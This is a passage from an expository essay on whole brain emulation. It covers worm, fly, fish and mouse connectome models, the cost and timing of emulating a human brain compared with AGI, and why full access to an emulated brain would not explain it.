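Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested whether the worm's wiring predicts how signals spread. They held each worm still and used light to stimulate one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others. Across 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Of the measured pairs, 6% showed a reliable response by a strict statistical standard.

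The team then simulated the same experiment, using synapse counts from the connectome and common assumptions about how neurons behave. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but R², a measure of fit that equals 1 for a perfect prediction, was below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. The fit improved when the team let the strength and sign of each connection vary to match the data, but it was still poor, so wrong strengths were not the only problem.

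Part of the reason is that some signals don't pass through synapses. Neurons also release neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptors. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with mutant worms that have trouble releasing these chemicals, and the wiring predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better, though still badly.

In normal worms, some of these drifting signals took effect in less than a second. This weakens the argument Dalrymple set out, that fast chemical signals can cross only the gap at a synapse. A worm is only about 50 micrometres thick, so chemicals have little distance to cover, and the problem may be less serious in larger brains. But worm modellers have to account for these signals. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included neuropeptides, and *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) presents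 a newer simulation that still leaves out signalling beyond the synapse.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

An adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons. The FlyWire project mapped the brain of one female, including more than 50 million synapses. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned the map into a working model of 127,400 neurons.

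They used the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron and added a second equation, which makes a neuron's input g fade over time. If v is the neuron's voltage, then

T dv/dt = g − (v − v_rest),

τ dg/dt = −g.

The resting voltage is −52 millivolts and the threshold is −45 millivolts. After a spike, the neuron stays silent for 2.2 milliseconds. T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When neuron j fires, the input to each neuron i that it connects to jumps, after a short delay, by

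w = ± (number of synapses from j to i) × W_syn.

The sign is positive if neuron j excites other cells and negative if it inhibits them. Software had predicted each neuron's chemical transmitter from the microscope images. The team treated neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory, including those that release dopamine or serotonin.

The only free parameter is W_syn, the effect of a single synapse. The team took every other value from earlier measurements and models. They set W_syn to 0.275 millivolts because this made the motor neuron MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. With these values, a single spike from one neuron can make a resting neuron fire only if roughly 160 or more excitatory synapses connect the two. Weaker connections need several spikes close together.

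### What the fly model got right and wrong

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the model, activating the sugar neurons at 100 spikes a second made MN9 fire in every simulation. The team had tuned W_syn to produce this response, but when they randomly shuffled the connection strengths and kept the same W_syn, MN9 fired in only one simulation out of 100.

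Shiu and colleagues then tested the model's predictions in living flies by using light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would make MN9 fire and that the other 95 would not. Ten of the 11 made flies lift the proboscis, but only four of the 95 did.

The model also predicted that taste neurons called Ir94e neurons suppress MN9. These neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to it. Experiments then confirmed that activating them makes flies less likely to extend the proboscis for weak sugar, though the flies still respond to strong sugar.

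The team used grooming as an independent test of the model. Flies clean their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there become active. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to aBN1, a cell that helps trigger grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. Although the numbers are similar, only the first group strongly activated aBN1, both in the model and in recordings from living flies. The team found three inhibitory neurons in the wiring that might explain the difference, but had not yet tested them in living flies.

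Of the model's 164 testable predictions, 91% agreed with experiments. This figure slightly overstates the model's success, because most of the 106 cell types screened have no effect on the proboscis. Always guessing "no effect" would have been correct for about 87% of them, while the model was correct for about 95%. Its accuracy on the remaining predictions was 84%, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number.

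The exact value of W_syn doesn't matter much. Raising it by 30% reduced overall accuracy to 88%, and lowering it by 30% reduced it to 85%. The assumption that glutamate is inhibitory matters more. When the team made glutamate excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

Some of the model's mistakes result from its simplifications. In real flies, activating a cell type called Phantom triggers feeding, possibly by silencing another inhibitory neuron that normally suppresses it. In the model, all neurons are silent until something activates them, so Phantom has nothing to silence. The model also missed the role of Usnea, a cell type whose effect seems to depend on neuropeptides.

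The model also omits hunger, gap junctions and learning, and Shiu and colleagues do not expect its absolute firing rates to be accurate. Each simulation covered one second. The model includes most of the brain's neurons and uses a real connectome, but it treats all neurons alike except for whether they excite or inhibit others. Zanichelli, Shiu and colleagues later listed diverse cell types among the requirements for a minimal brain emulation, so the model arguably falls short of one.

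### Eon's embodied fly

The FlyWire map covers only the brain and omits the ventral nerve cord, which resembles a spinal cord and contains the motor neurons for the legs. A model of the brain alone therefore cannot show how a command becomes a step. In 2025 researchers released a fully proofread connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons, 33,000 of them in the cord. Another map of the fly's whole nervous system appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, this map suggests that many local circuits share the control of behaviour. If so, even a perfect model of the brain would lack some of the circuits that control the fly's behaviour.

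Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, used the brain-only map for a virtual fly released in March 2026. In a video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean itself, and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy".

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the system worked. The company's engineers had combined Shiu and colleagues' brain model with a published model of the fly's visual system and with NeuroMechFly, an 87-joint physics model of the body. Every 15 milliseconds, the software turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons and updates the brain model. It then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain and passes it to separate controllers trained to imitate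 the movements of real flies.

| Behaviour | What the brain model contributes | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | One type of output neuron sets the forward speed | A trained controller moves the legs |
| Turning | Two types of output neuron steer | The same controller carries out the turn |
| Grooming | Virtual dust activates touch neurons, which activate the grooming circuit | The body software carries out the foreleg movements |
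| Feeding | Taste neurons activate MN9 | The body software moves the proboscis |
| Seeing | Receives signals from the visual model, with little effect on behaviour | The visual model calculates the signals |
| Escaping | Looming objects activate escape neurons | Eon had not yet added this behaviour to the body |

The brain model therefore influences what the fly does and when, but the controllers work out how to move the legs. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from its brain, and Eon uses only a handful. Its engineers set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. They cautioned that the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

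Andregg's 91% almost certainly comes from the 2024 paper, where 91% of a bodiless brain model's predictions about feeding and grooming circuits agreed with experiments. Neither Andregg nor Eon's engineers described a test of how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one. Another Eon announcement, in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gave the older model's accuracy as 95%, which matches that model's score on the 106 cell types.

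Other neuroscientists quickly criticised the announcement. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus argued that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to the body in the same way. He said Eon hadn't published enough detail to show that its model was more accurate than a random network.

A virtual animal can move realistically without having the right brain. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed this by connecting a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body. They used reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, to train an artificial network that converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. Their "digital sphinx" learned a realistic fly's walk, even though worms have no legs.

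The comparison with Eon's fly is imperfect. The Transmitter reported that Eon had also used reinforcement learning to join the parts together, but Eon's engineers described controllers that imitate real flies and connections they set by hand. In both accounts, a separate controller produces the fly's gait, so the gait is not good evidence for the brain model. The evidence is better for the circuits that trigger grooming and feeding, which Shiu and colleagues had tested in real flies. Eon could test the whole system by shuffling the brain's wiring and checking whether the virtual fly still finds food and cleans itself.

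Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly was not a "full blown copy" and suggested calling it an embodied model, which is a fairer description than "uploaded animal".

### Fish, mice and human-sized networks

The larval zebrafish is the vertebrate closest to having a full connectome. It has about 100,000 neurons, and researchers have imaged a whole larval brain finely enough to see its synapses, but as of 2025 they were still proofreading the result. A 2024 model used a map of about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem, including circuits that control eye position. It correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish.

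Mouse brains have about 70 million neurons. To make the largest dense map so far, the MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and then reconstructed a cubic millimetre of the tissue. The map contains around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but covers only 0.2% of the brain. By January 2025, people had proofread just over 1,700 of its axons. A cubic millimetre of human cortex is less than a millionth of a human brain.

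Because so little of the wiring data is available, large models of mammalian cortex fill in the missing connections from statistics. In 2020 the Allen Institute published a model of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by a ring of 179,000 simpler ones. The researchers estimated the connections from many separate experiments and adjusted them until the neurons fired at realistic rates. They presented moving stripes to the model and compared its responses with recordings from living mice, including which directions of movement each type of neuron responded to most strongly.

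Independent experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about how visual cortex is organised. But in 2023 another team found that the pattern of electrical currents across the model's layers did not match recordings. The team had to change the connection strengths and add feedback to improve the match. The model can respond to a film, but it has no body and no way to act on the visual input.

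The Blue Brain Project, which began in Switzerland in 2005, built a larger model of the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch. One recent version has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Software placed neurons of 60 shapes in a virtual block of tissue, connected them where their branches came close, and removed connections until the density looked right. The model's responses to simulated whisker movements resembled those of living animals over milliseconds. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this method produces a possible connectome, which is realistic only statistically. The Human Brain Project, a European programme with related ambitions, ran from 2013 to 2023 and ended without a working simulation of a human brain.

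Other researchers have used simplified neurons to run networks that approach the size of a human brain. These networks test whether hardware can handle so many neurons and connections, and Zanichelli and colleagues class them as feasibility tests. The networks do not reproduce any particular person's brain, because nobody has a human connectome to work from.

### Learning, and the individual animal

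None of these models has learned the way its animal does. Worms can learn to prefer an odour they associate with food. Zebrafish larvae gradually stop trying to escape a harmless stimulus, and the lasting form of this learning requires new proteins. Male flies remember being rejected by a female. Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories, as Andregg acknowledged, because its brain model has no plasticity rules. The Blue Brain model includes short-term plasticity, which is too brief for lasting memories.

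Most of the tests also compare a model with other members of its species rather than with the animal whose brain supplied the wiring. The FlyWire connectome came from one female, while Shiu and colleagues checked their predictions against other flies. Even genetically identical flies can differ in their habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right that lasts for days. A model could predict feeding correctly for flies in general and still miss the habits of the fly it came from, which would be a serious failure in an emulation of a particular person.

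Work on zebrafish should allow a more direct test. Researchers recorded over 70,000 neurons in one larva for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, and they are now mapping the same fish's connectome. They could then build a model from that wiring and compare its activity with the recordings. However, the recordings capture only about one image a second, too slow to show individual spikes.

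## What a human emulation would cost to run and when one could arrive

Even with a complete scan of a human brain and a good model of every part, researchers would need a computer that could run the emulation. Because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. More recent estimates span a narrower range because they assume particular models of neurons and synapses.

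### Counting the operations

The computing power an emulation needs is the number of parts multiplied by the updates per second and the arithmetic operations in each update. Simulations of spiking neurons typically advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so every neuron and synapse needs 10,000 updates a second.

Zanichelli and colleagues considered two versions of a human brain. The first uses leaky integrate-and-fire point neurons and simple synapses. The second divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley currents, and its synapses weaken with use and then recover. A writer on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026), in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, worked through the second version:

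- Neurons: 86 billion × 10,000 updates × 345 operations ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.
- Synapses: 170 trillion × 10,000 updates × 8 operations ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

Synapses account for 98% of the computation, so simplifying the neurons saves very little. A point neuron needs at most about 40 operations per millisecond, or 3.4 × 10¹⁵ per second for all the brain's neurons, while five-compartment neurons need almost 90 times as many. But the computer still has to update the synapses, and Schons estimates that a human brain made of the simplest neurons would need about 10¹⁹ operations per second in total.

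### Why memory and communication become the limit

The H100, a chip widely used for AI, can do about 67 trillion operations of this kind per second, so the arithmetic alone would take about 209,000 chips. The company xAI's Colossus cluster has 100,000 H100s and would manage about 6.7 × 10¹⁸ of these operations per second, half the rate required to run the model. Zanichelli and colleagues note that Colossus could in theory exceed 10²⁰ operations per second, but the chips reach that speed only when they multiply large, dense tables of numbers, as AI models do. A brain's connections are sparse and irregular, so the theoretical figure makes emulation look easier than it is.

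Fetching the data from memory is harder than doing the arithmetic. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, the chips have to read 27 exabytes every second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second, so an emulation would need 9 million chips if they reused none of the data they fetched. djbinder estimates 400,000 to a million chips after allowing for reuse. The problem has been growing for decades, because processors have become about three times faster every two years, while memory has become only 1.6 times faster and the links between chips 1.4 times faster.

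In the largest attempt so far, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 chips in 2024. They extrapolated the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and used about 600 synapses per neuron, which Schons says is five to ten times too few. The model still ran at only 1/120 of the speed of a real brain, mainly because the chips had to wait for data from one another.

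Much of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so over 99.9% of synapse updates record that nothing happened. An event-driven simulation leaves each synapse alone until a spike arrives and then works out what its state should be. For example, if a synapse had a fraction x₀ of its resources available after the last spike, then after a time t it has

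x(t) = 1 − (1 − x₀)·exp(−t/τ_rec).

An update of this kind takes about 100 operations instead of 8, but a synapse needs only about one update per second instead of 10,000. The synapses then require 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, about 800 times fewer than before. The whole brain's total falls by less because Hodgkin–Huxley neurons change continuously and still need an update at every step. Djbinder expects that total to fall by a factor of 10 to 50.

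Memory is then the main limit, since the chips have to store every synapse, active or not. Long-term plasticity, which Zanichelli and colleagues left out, roughly doubles the storage to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Storing some numbers less precisely cuts this to 3.5 petabytes, and deleting the weakest synapses could cut it to about 2. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 2 petabytes would fill 25,000 chips. Djbinder rounds this to 20,000, which would cost $40,000 an hour to rent at $2 per chip.

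At least one existing supercomputer is, by its specifications, powerful enough to run a human emulation. El Capitan, in the United States, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and can do about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, while djbinder's central estimate requires 6 × 10¹⁷. The software is further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues found that most neuroscience simulations still run on single chips or small clusters, and few programs support event-driven methods. Some specialised chips are event-driven by design, but the largest such system Zanichelli and colleagues mention, Hala Point, has 128 billion synapses, and a human brain has over 1,300 times as many.

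### How fast it could run

Adding chips does not speed up an emulation indefinitely, because every chip has to finish one step before any can start the next. At normal human speed, each step lasts 100 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, each step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 microseconds for synapses and communication. At ten times human speed, each step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. Djbinder therefore estimates a maximum of around five times human speed.

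That ceiling depends on the neuron model. Point neurons would need only about a tenth of a microsecond of computation per step, and communication between chips would set the limit. A message takes about a microsecond to travel from one chip to another and back, so even the simplest emulation could not run at much more than 100 times human speed. Reaching five times human speed would require running 600 times faster than the Fudan model, with several times as many synapses.

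### The weakest inputs

These figures are rough, and several of the inputs are guesses. Djbinder produced the detailed calculations with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The table gives djbinder's low, central and high estimates, along with the effect of changing other inputs in proportion.

| Assumption | Chips needed | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Delete most of the weak synapses | 10,000 | $20,000 |
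| Delete some of them (the central estimate) | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Keep every synapse | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Keep every synapse and store plasticity at full precision | 56,000 | $110,000 |
| Central estimate, but with 1,000 trillion synapses | 120,000 | $240,000 |
| Central estimate, but with 500 compartments per neuron | 230,000 | $460,000 |
| Update every synapse at every step | 400,000 to 1 million | $800,000 to $2 million |

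Deleting synapses is the most doubtful saving. Djbinder acknowledges that nobody has shown it to be safe in a realistic brain simulation, and a synapse that is weak today might have strengthened as the person learned. Skipping this step doubles the cost from $40,000 to $80,000 an hour, and the higher figure is a safer central estimate for an emulation that can learn.

The level of detail matters even more. Zanichelli and colleagues think an accurate model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron, and neither of their versions includes neuromodulators or glia. Distillation could make an emulation much cheaper, but nobody knows by how much. Errors in the estimated firing rate matter less than either. In the central case, the arithmetic would need only about 5,000 chips while memory would need 20,000, so the amount of arithmetic could quadruple before the emulation needed more chips.

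### The price compared with people and AI

A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. An emulation running at one to five times human speed would cost $8,000 to $40,000 for each hour of the person's thinking, or 40 to 200 times as much.

AI models are far cheaper than people at many tasks. djbinder estimates that a leading model could write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulated person would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, about a million times as much. The comparison is a little unfair because the emulated person might write a better memo, but the 20,000 chips needed to run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once. djbinder estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 will be equivalent to 40 million H100s, which could run about 2,000 emulations if they did nothing else.

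Future emulations should cost less. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 41 users answering *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* gave a middle estimate of $5,300 for an hour of the emulation's own time, with a range from $90 to $236,000. That is plausible for a machine built decades from now, since $40,000 would fall to $2,500 in 20 years if the price of fast memory halved every five years. But cheaper hardware would also reduce the cost of running AI models, so emulations would still cost much more than AI models.

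### Forecasts of when emulation will arrive

The best-known early forecast comes from Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. He assumed that emulation requires affordable computing power, a way to scan a human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. It arrives when the last of these does:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

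Sandberg simulated the arrival of brain emulation 100,000 times, drawing dates at random based on past trends in computing and his own guesses about research. Among the runs in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064. Half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. In a fifth of all runs, computers never became powerful enough for emulation.

Hardware arrived last in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg limited the computing budget to a billion dollars, and AI companies now spend far more than that. If djbinder's chip count is roughly right, neuroscience is now a bigger obstacle than hardware. Sandberg thought progress would be hardest to predict in that case, because a breakthrough could come suddenly after years when the field seemed stuck. By then, computers might be able to run many emulations at once.

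Schons gives somewhat earlier dates. He and his colleagues released an interactive model of costs and dates, the Brain Emulation Guesstimator, with their 2025 survey. In his own essay, he estimates that researchers could accurately emulate a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's, within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, arriving between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He also expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not preserve any particular person's memories or personality.

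In late 2025, the median estimate in Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073. On another Metaculus question, forecasters gave a 1% chance that emulation will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts what kind of computer system would first have conscious experiences. The median expert gave machine learning a 50% chance and brain simulation 15%, yet the experts thought brain simulations were more likely than machine-learning systems to be capable of consciousness in principle (88% versus 70%). Some expected machine learning to come first because it already exists and attracts heavy investment, while past brain simulation projects have disappointed. The survey is only indirect evidence about which route will reach AGI first, because a system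 could be highly intelligent without being conscious. It also probably included too many people who take digital minds seriously.

### Will AGI come first?

Most forecasts put AGI earlier than a human emulation, and the predicted dates for AGI have been getting earlier. In an early 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AGI in the 2030s. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in a 2022 survey.

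AI has advanced a great deal since then. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a major problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). AI still does worse at open-ended research. Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that two leading models had failed to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed.

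The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would probably match the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). Even Erdil's date is earlier than Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. For emulation to come first, AI progress would have to slow sharply for a decade or more while neuroscience sped up.

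### How AI could speed up emulation

If AGI does come first, it will also change when emulation arrives, because AI could do much of the research. djbinder estimates how long emulation would take from that point:

- 3 to 12 months to work out the rules by which neurons and synapses change;
- 2 to 4 months to scan and emulate at least one mouse and check the result against mouse behaviour;
- 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain and reconstruct it.

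Each stage depends on the one before, so the total time is roughly the sum of the stages. Djbinder thinks the whole process would take at least six months, even with about $10 billion of equipment and no failures, and more realistically over a year. If Patel is right about 2030, the first emulation could arrive in the early 2030s, roughly 15 years before Schons's optimistic date and 40 years before the Metaculus estimate. But someone would still have to want to build it, even though cheaper AI could already do the same work.

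AI would speed up tracing and proofreading neurons the most, since computers can do all of that work. It could also choose more informative experiments on plasticity, so that fewer measurements are needed. This could save a lot of money, because djbinder estimates that one million measurements of how neurons change would cost about $100 million, while 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

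AI might replace many of those experiments with simulations of the molecules inside a synapse. These simulations are currently extremely slow. One took about ten days on one computer to simulate ten seconds in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a dendrite where a synapse forms. Djbinder estimates that a simulated measurement now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. But better algorithms could greatly reduce that cost, whereas even a very capable AI could not make living cells grow much faster.

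Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to study plasticity. For the scan, technicians would have to cut the brain into about 1.2 million cubic-millimetre blocks, each of which takes four or five days to embed in gel, expand, stain and image. More laboratories could process more blocks at once, but djbinder thinks the chemical preparation would still take several weeks. If researchers discovered after the scan that they had failed to label an important molecule, they could lose much more time, because the scan would have destroyed the brain and they could not scan it again.

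Schons also doubts that AI would speed up the whole process as much as it speeds up individual steps. There are dozens of steps, many have to happen in order, and some depend on laboratory skills that people take years to learn. A highly capable AI might learn those skills faster, but the chemistry would take just as long.

Testing is probably where djbinder's schedule is most optimistic. A few months of work on mice might not reveal slow-acting errors in the learning rules. Even at five times human speed, testing whether an emulated person stays stable for ten subjective years would take two years. A year or so after AGI is therefore a reasonable estimate for the first running emulation, but not for one that people could safely trust with a long job.

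### Emulation as a hedge

Some researchers think emulation is worth pursuing even if AGI will probably come from machine learning. In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, Koene (2024) starts from *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner argued that AI companies were increasing computing power unusually quickly and could not keep doing so for long. By the end of the decade, a single cluster might cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion, close to the most anyone could afford. If AGI had not arrived by then, it might take much longer.

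Koene concentrated on that second possibility. If larger models failed to produce AGI at an affordable price, researchers would need new ideas and might have to get them from the human brain. He argued that they should study whole brains because intelligence may depend on how several algorithms work together. Detailed emulations would let them follow a single thought through the circuits that produce it and test what effect each part has.

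The stall in AI progress that Koene wanted to insure against has not happened so far. Larger models and better training have continued to produce large gains, and since he wrote, AI has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This progress makes a stall less likely, and so lowers the value of insuring against one, but it doesn't refute his argument, because the slowdown that Aschenbrenner described would not come until the early 2030s.

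The science Koene hoped to draw on has advanced too. Carboncopies, the organisation that published his essay, describes recent progress in mapping brain structure as extraordinary, but says recording detailed activity in living brains remains difficult. The maps could help AI researchers long before anyone completes a human emulation.

It is less clear that they would supply the missing ideas. djbinder reviewed the main advances in deep learning and found that neuroscience had strongly influenced only two, the original idea of neural networks and the convolutional networks used to recognise images. It had no influence on many of the others, including the transformer design behind today's language models. djbinder also considered a case much like Koene's, with a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience would reveal something fundamental and bring AGI forward by five years. On average that would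 speed up AI by 10%, which djbinder considers generous. A $100 million investment in emulation would pay for only a small part of the relevant neuroscience, and djbinder expects it to bring AGI forward by about a day.

That average understates the value of a hedge, which is meant to help mainly in the unlikely case where everything else fails. Koene's argument still supports a modest programme of brain mapping, but it gives little reason to expect AGI to come from a finished emulation. His plan also depends on researchers learning how the brain's algorithms work. If they learned that, they could build the algorithms directly and would no longer need to copy a whole brain.

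## Why full access to an emulated brain would not explain it

The owners of a human emulation could read the voltage of any neuron and the strength of any synapse at any moment. Nobody has had anything close to this for a living brain, but even such complete data may not show how the person's mind works. Researchers can already read every part of a simple computer chip and of an artificial neural network, and the data has not been enough to explain either system.

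### Access, prediction and explanation

The strict definition of emulation uses a system's state x, its input I and a rule f for updating the state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)).

Access means being able to read every number in x, which for a brain includes every voltage and synapse strength. Prediction means finding out what the system will do, and the owners could manage that by applying f over and over, in other words by running the emulation. An explanation should let people predict the system without running it. That usually means finding a much smaller set of variables, z, that people can calculate from x and that follow a rule of their own:

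z = π(x) and z(t+1) ≈ h(I, z(t)).

In the arcade game Pong, players move paddles up and down to bounce a ball across a screen. Anyone who knows the positions of the paddles and ball, and the ball's velocity, can tell whether the next shot will miss. Those few numbers are z, and the rules for bouncing are h. Someone who simulated the machine transistor by transistor would get the same answer, but could study the voltages for weeks without discovering that the game has a ball.

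Byrnes uses Pong to argue that copying without understanding is impractical. He says that even the fastest modern computer could not simulate the machine's individual transistors in real time, whereas almost any computer can easily run a program written from the rules of the game. This argument about computing power is less persuasive for brains, because models of neurons already leave out most of what happens inside a cell, and at least one existing supercomputer might be able to run a human emulation. The example works better as a point about explanation, because even a full-speed transistor simulation would not give anyone the rules of Pong.

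Psychology already offers some candidates for z in an emulated person, such as beliefs, desires and moods. People use these to predict one another fairly well, and could use them to predict an emulation. But they would lack π, a way to calculate a belief or a mood from billions of voltages. Until someone found π, the emulation's owners would understand its mind about as well as its friends did, even with full access to its brain.

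A complete explanation of an emulated brain may not exist. Some systems are computationally irreducible, which means that no method can predict exactly what they will do faster than running them. Rough predictions can still work. Nobody can track every molecule in a gas, but its pressure and temperature follow simple laws.

The difference between running an emulation and explaining it matters most for rare behaviour. If an emulation did something dangerous in one hour out of a million, its owners would have to run it for about a million hours to see it once. At $40,000 an hour, that would cost $40 billion. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, wants to avoid this problem in AI models. Its researchers hope to use facts about the algorithm a model has learned to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically, even if they have never seen it fail (Winer, 2026, *A Mike's-Eye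 View of ARC's Research*).

### Neuroscience methods on a video game chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understood. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I, and a near-identical chip used in Atari's early games console. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon through a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 main transistors, which act as switches. With this wiring map and the known behaviour of a transistor, the team could simulate the voltage on every wire. The simulated chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which Jonas and Kording treated as its behaviours.

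The simulation was in effect a slow emulation of the chip. It ran 1,000 clock cycles per second, while the real console ran about 1.2 million, so simulating ten seconds of a game took over three hours.

Engineering students learn to understand such a chip as a hierarchy. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then does arithmetic or changes the contents of its registers, which are small stores for numbers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this hierarchy they could recover from the data.

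The researchers first analyzed the chip's connectivity, using an algorithm designed to find cell types in connectomes. It sorted the transistors around three registers into groups. One group held stored values, others mostly inverted signals, and another controlled when the registers could use a shared data line. These patterns were real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups revealed little about how it computes.

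The lesion study disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of 1,565 others stopped none. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. The transistors do simple jobs such as adding, and a game fails if it needs that job while starting up. But a neuroscientist who got this result from a brain might conclude that some cells were specialized for Donkey Kong.

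To study tuning, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels, much as some neurons in the visual system do. The researchers examined five of these transistors and knew from the chip's design that none was directly involved in setting the brightness. The correlation probably came from differences between stages of the game.

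They also averaged activity over whole regions of the chip, as brain scans do, and applied Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of region X improves predictions of region Y beyond what Y's own past allows. They correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. But in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong they found a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently. The regional averages also contained rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of its computation.

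Finally, they summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors as six patterns over time. Some closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. This was probably their best result, since it recovered variables that engineers use, but it did not show what the chip did with them.

These methods relate transistors to a game, a pixel or one another, but none supplies the concepts in between, such as "instruction" or "adder". Jonas and Kording thought they would have done better if they had known to look for adders or could have controlled exactly which instructions the chip carried out. They had also recorded only the first moments of three games.

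### Would brains be easier to explain?

Neuroscientists can reply that their methods suit brains better than chips. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that tuning studies may be more justified in brains, whose areas are more strongly modular. The psychologist Bernard Baars started from a similar view, which Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe in a commentary on language models. In this view, vision, language and the control of movement each depend on fast, largely independent circuits, and a shared "global workspace" lets them exchange information.

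The choice of games also made the chip a hard case for lesion studies. The differences between Donkey Kong and Pitfall are in the software on the cartridge, so no part of the chip could have been specific to either. A brain, by contrast, stores its skills in its synapses, and damage to particular areas reliably impairs speech or sight. Shiu and colleagues made flies lift their feeding tubes by activating particular types of neuron, most of which they had predicted from the wiring.

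So brain lesions are probably more informative than transistor lesions, but they mainly show where something happens, and Jonas and Kording regard knowing that as only the earliest step towards understanding. In other ways the chip should have been much easier to understand than a brain. It has a few thousand parts of one type and does exactly the same thing every time, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, behaves partly at random, and can shift a function from a damaged area to a healthy one.

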